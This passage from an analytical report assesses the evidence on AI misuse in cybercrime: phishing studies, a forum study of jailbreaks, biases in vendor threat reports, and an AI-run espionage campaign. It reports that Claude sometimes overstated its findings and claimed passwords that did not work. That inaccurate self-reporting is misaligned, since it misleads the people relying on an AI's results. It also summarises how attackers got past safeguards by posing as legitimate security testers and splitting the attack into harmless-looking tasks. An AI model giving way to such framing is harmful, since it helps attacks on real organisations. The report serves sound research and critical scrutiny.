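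The two experiments used different models and participants and asked the human experts to do different things, so we can't tell why AI matched the experts in one and fell well short in the other. There isn't much other evidence to settle it. Czybik and colleagues reviewed nine earlier studies, not including the 101-person experiment, and found none that had tested AI-personalised emails on a large number of real recipients or compared them with personal emails written by humans. Neither experiment tracked what people did after clicking, so we don't know how many would have gone on to give away a password or lose money.

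### Cybercrime

In much of the academic work on AI and hacking, researchers jailbreak models to see what the models can do. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) argue in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* that this is a poor guide to what criminals do, because what works in a well-equipped laboratory may be useless to a criminal business. They looked instead at what criminals say to each other.

The Cambridge-led researchers searched a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels for AI-related words. They kept the 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025. Two researchers analysed about 3,200 of these closely, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions.

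Most of the threads had little to do with using AI to write code or hack. A language model sorted all of them and classified only 2,603 as being on the subject, and about a fifth of those were irrelevant. The model was bad at finer distinctions, so there is no reliable count of users who said AI had helped them do something they couldn't do before.

AI coding tools mostly benefited people who could already code. They used chatbots to fix errors and write routine software, often for legitimate jobs or hobbies. Beginners got little out of the tools, partly because it was easier to use ready-made scripts that other criminals sell or give away. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new software flaw. These results support Talos's finding that AI leaves a wide gap between novices and experts, and they are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's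 claim that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers.

AI was more useful for schemes that make a little money many times over. Forum users filled websites with AI-written articles to earn advertising revenue, ran social media bots, sold AI-written ebooks and produced material for romance scams. Even these schemes took a lot of human work. AI also hurt some of them, because Google's AI summaries took visitors away from the spam sites and some romance scammers complained that potential victims were talking to chatbots instead.

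The study is also relevant to Recorded Future's suggestion that criminals discuss AI less as they grow familiar with it. Threads about automating articles peaked early and then declined. The researchers think this may be because the methods had started to work and people no longer needed to discuss them. But talk of "Dark AI", chatbots sold specifically for crime, also declined from early 2024, and the researchers found hardly any sign that these products had been useful.

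Safeguards look more effective in the forum posts than in the phishing experiment or Talos's logs. From late 2024, forum users complained that jailbreaks were hard to find and often stopped working within days. Many turned to open-weight models, whose safeguards stay broken once someone breaks them, but found them slower and less capable. These findings may be compatible, since a request for a phishing email is easier to disguise than one for malware. Safeguards can also slow down a criminal business without stopping a determined individual.

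The researchers later extended their data to 10 July 2026 and read another 575 threads. The main change was that forum users began adopting Claude for coding in large numbers in January, as legitimate programmers were doing. They still mostly used it for ordinary software, and beginners still complained that they couldn't get useful results. Forum users also began using AI agents, mainly for dull administrative jobs and running bots. Many people announced that they had finished a project with AI and then complained that they couldn't make money from it. Producing software faster may not be worth much to any one person if everyone can do it.

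Hughes and colleagues found no evidence of major disruption to the hacking side of cybercrime up to mid-2026. This is good evidence about the ordinary criminals who use open forums, but much weaker evidence about governments and closed criminal groups, which rarely discuss their work there. Successful users may also keep quiet, though the researchers reasonably point out that if AI had transformed hacking, someone would probably be selling tools or lessons on the forums. An attack like JADEPUFFER, the ransomware operation run largely by an AI agent, could still happen without appearing in this data.

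## How far threat reports can be trusted as evidence

The public knows about JADEPUFFER because Sysdig chose to write about it. Company reports are often the only evidence on state hackers and closed criminal groups, so any faults in them end up in much of what people write about AI misuse.

### Selection

A security company sees only some attacks and publishes reports on only some of those. In *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay argue that companies favour striking attacks on organisations that could afford to become customers, because public reports advertise their subscriptions and protection services. One threat-intelligence researcher told them that to get into a public report, an attack "needs to be something unique".

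A study of 629 reports that commercial vendors published between 2009 and 2018 found that only 82 (13%) discussed threats to civil society, which includes activists, journalists and charities. Only 22 made those threats their main subject. That alone doesn't prove that vendors neglect civil society, because hackers might target it less often. The study found stronger evidence in the reporting on the Russian group APT28. Civil society made up 36% of the targets in one of the group's phishing campaigns, second only to the military, yet only 15 of 57 commercial reports on APT28 mentioned civil society.

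The choice of what to report probably distorts the evidence on AI in both directions. New uses of AI tend to get reported, which makes AI look more important than it is. Everyday uses, such as a scammer having a chatbot fix his spelling, go unrecorded because they aren't interesting enough to write about, which hides part of AI's role. AI developers have a different bias from security vendors, because the victims are not the developers' main customers. Anthropic's September 2026 report, for instance, included surveillance systems built to monitor dissidents.

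Selective reporting makes it hard to say how common a threat is, but it doesn't cast much doubt on whether the reported cases happened. Maschmeyer and colleagues also accept that public reports help potential victims defend themselves.

Paying for the full service doesn't solve the problem either. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) used one client's subscriptions to compare indicators of compromise from two leading vendors. These indicators are technical traces, such as server addresses and file fingerprints, that let others check for an attack. Both vendors claimed to track the same 22 groups of attackers, but only 2.5% to 4.0% of the indicators for those groups appeared in both vendors' data, depending on the type of indicator.

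If the vendors had searched independently, such a small overlap would mean that at least one of them had missed the great majority of what there was to find. But each vendor sees a lot through its own clients' networks, so they may have looked in different places and missed less than the overlap suggests. The data are from 2013 to 2018, and we don't know whether Recorded Future was one of the vendors, because the researchers had to keep them anonymous. Still, the small overlap is a good reason not to conclude much from one company's failure to find something.

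### Commercial incentives

Companies that sell security products benefit when customers are worried. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) claimed that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. Two of its four authors were at MIT's Sloan School of Management, and the other two worked for Safe Security, which sells software for managing cyber risk. The paper urged executives to adopt AI-powered defences.

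The figure comes from labelling groups of attackers as users of AI, without establishing whether each attack used it. It includes every attack by eight ransomware groups, 2,272 out of 2,811. Removing the label from LockBit alone, which had 815 attacks, would cut the share from 81% to 52%. The source cited for Akira, which had 314 attacks, is a web page whose title describes the group as poised to launch AI-driven attacks in 2025, after the period being counted. The label is more plausible for FunkSec, which had only 74 attacks, under 3% of the total. That group probably used generative AI to help develop its ransomware, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Why ‘AI-Powered’ Cyber-Attacks Are Not a Serious Threat …Yet*.

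The paper also gave WannaCry as an example of an AI-powered attack, although WannaCry spread in 2017, five years before ChatGPT came out. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) reports that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who monitors many of the groups, called the findings "almost complete nonsense". MIT Sloan took the paper down and said it was being updated. Siegel replied that the paper's main points were that AI use in ransomware was increasing and that people should find a way to measure it, which is a far more modest claim than its subtitle, "When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven".

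Safe Security's interest in the result doesn't prove that it caused the error, and the MIT researchers put their names to the same method.

Security companies also criticise exaggeration, including by other vendors. Recorded Future complained that four reports between July and November 2025 had each announced a "first-ever" AI attack, and that vendors were making "stronger claims than can be independently verified". Two of the four were not real attacks. PromptLock was the academic prototype, which ESET had mistaken for the first AI-powered ransomware, according to Slashdot's *First AI-Powered 'Self-Composing' Ransomware Was Actually Just a University Research Project*. MalTerminal was almost certainly an experiment too, because it can write an analysis of the malware it produces.

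The evidence for Lamehug is stronger. Ukraine's computer emergency team discovered it, and it has been attributed to APT28 with moderate confidence. Recorded Future says Lamehug may be the first AI malware used in a state-sponsored operation. The fourth report, Anthropic's account of an espionage campaign, is harder to judge.

Recorded Future's complaint deserves some extra weight because it goes against the company's simplest commercial interest. But a company can also win customers by seeming more measured than its rivals, and the article ends with an invitation to see how Recorded Future's product tracks Lamehug.

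Playing down a threat can also be a mistake. In April 2026 Marcus Hutchins, who stopped WannaCry and now works for the security firm Expel, told Scholes that for fully autonomous malware to exist, someone would have to build it and make it available. He had tested AI models and found that a beginner tended to get malware that didn't work. Five months later Anthropic reported on free frameworks such as PentAGI. The cases Anthropic described weren't fully autonomous, because people still set the targets, but much of what Hutchins thought someone would have to build was already available.

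### Verification

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences. They also split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude then searched for weaknesses, exploited them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. The group targeted about 30 organisations and got into a handful.

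Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pace, volume and pattern of requests, but did not explain exactly what the percentage measures. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. The person's share of that time would typically be only a few percent, so the overall estimate either measures something other than time or includes other human work.

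The estimate may also leave out the hardest part of the work, which was building the framework that directed Claude. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that people had to build it, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He thought the operation would have taken a team of about ten without Claude, but this estimate of uplift rests on Anthropic's own judgement.

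Beaumont objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise and that the techniques were all off-the-shelf. Murray (2025) explains in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that without indicators, other organisations can't tell whether the same attackers have hit them. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wrote that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had accelerated and which ones standard tools could have done. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. That may well have helped defenders, but it didn't let the public check the claims.

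Publishing the indicators would not have settled the main dispute. A server address can help confirm that a break-in happened, but it can't show whether Claude or a person planned it. To check that, outsiders would need Claude's logs, or at least the prompts, code samples and failures that Easterly wanted. Anthropic could show these to an independent auditor in confidence.

Recorded Future's contested level 4 rating isn't independent confirmation, because the company was rating the attack as Anthropic had described it.

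Anthropic reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, which made the attack look less impressive. Including these details makes it less likely that Anthropic was simply trying to frighten people, though Anthropic sells AI and the report recommends using AI for defence.

Later evidence makes the claim more believable. Google and Sysdig have since described other attacks in which AI agents did much of the work. Anthropic's September 2026 report also gives outsiders more to check. Its account of a Russian espionage operation has a section for indicators of compromise and names seven pieces of malware. Microsoft had already described the same method of attacking hotel guests. But none of this confirms the 80% to 90% figure for the 2025 campaign.

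CopyCop is much easier to check because its articles were public. Wack and colleagues found their own evidence of AI use in them, and The Washington Post and the US Treasury separately reported the network's links to Russian military intelligence. Together, these sources strongly support the claims that the network used AI and had Russian backing. They don't confirm which two Llama models it used or that its overall impact was significant.

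### Repetition

A claim can look better supported each time someone repeats it, even if nobody has checked it again. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. Its entry *AI-Powered Russian Disinformation Network Expands with Hundreds of Fake News Sites* repeats findings from Recorded Future's September 2025 report on CopyCop. The findings apparently came through a news article, and AI then generated the entry's summary.

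Recorded Future said only that CopyCop was very likely running its own models, but the entry states as fact that the network uses Llama 3. The entry also counts the harm as having already happened because the network had produced hundreds of websites with false political content, though it doesn't say how many people read them.

Because entries like this start from news articles, one company's report can lead to several entries. If one newspaper covers the report in a story about fake websites, and another covers it months later in a story about deepfakes, the monitor could record two incidents, and anyone counting entries would count the same investigation twice. Sources can also repeat each other. Recorded Future relied partly on The Washington Post for the link to Russian military intelligence, so a newspaper that cites Recorded Future for that link may just be repeating the Post.

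The false claim that 80% of ransomware attacks use AI spread in much the same way. Two articles repeated it, relying on the paper that MIT Sloan later withdrew. *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025) told readers in September 2025, five months after the date on the paper, that the statistic "isn't theoretical". *Artificial intelligence used in 80% of ransomware attacks* (Rosenquist, 2025) used the figure as its headline.

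A report's claims can also change as people repeat them. Anthropic said that the Chinese group targeted about 30 organisations in multiple countries, but CyberScoop's article opened by saying that Anthropic claimed the hackers had breached at least 30. Lee, in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, described them as about 30 "US targets". Lee was writing about a December 2025 congressional hearing for which Anthropic's report was the starting point, according to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) was more careful in its letter asking Anthropic to testify, which mentioned that Claude had fabricated some of its results.

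Press coverage can also add evidence. Klein, for example, explained in an interview with CyberScoop how much human work had gone into building the attackers' framework. A second article adds more when its author has asked new questions or found new data.

### What the number of cases can prove

A large number of reported cases doesn't prove that AI gives attackers a lot of uplift, though people sometimes treat it as proof in debates about AI risk. Uplift depends on what the attackers would have achieved without AI, which a count of cases doesn't measure. For example, Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. With the same number of accounts, the uplift could be small if they all belonged to skilled hackers who saved ten minutes a day, or large if even 50 belonged to beginners who could suddenly break into company networks.

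The number of reported cases also rises when an AI company gains users, improves its detection or decides to publish more. If none of those had changed, a rapid increase would suggest that attackers find AI useful, but it wouldn't show how useful.

The lack of any level 5 cases in Recorded Future's reports is decent evidence that attacks with no human oversight were not already common. Companies like to announce firsts, so one that had recognised such an attack would probably have published it. But the small number of advanced cases does not prove that future risk is low.

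Finding no attacks at level 5 doesn't rule out rare ones. Suppose analysts examined 1,000 attacks chosen at random and found none at that level. If p is the true share of attacks at level 5, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This doesn't fall to 5% until p is about 0.003, so as many as 3 attacks in 1,000 could plausibly be at level 5. Threat reports aren't based on random samples, so they can't support even that limit. They may also miss attackers who run open-weight models on their own machines, and spies who haven't been caught.

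Past cases are an even weaker guide to the future because AI models improve and attackers learn to use them. In late 2025 Recorded Future knew of only one level 4 case. By September 2026 Anthropic was reporting that the same way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated.

Future risk also depends on how much damage each attack does. In the Russian espionage operation that Anthropic described, one intrusion at a North African government agency exposed more than 300,000 national identity records.
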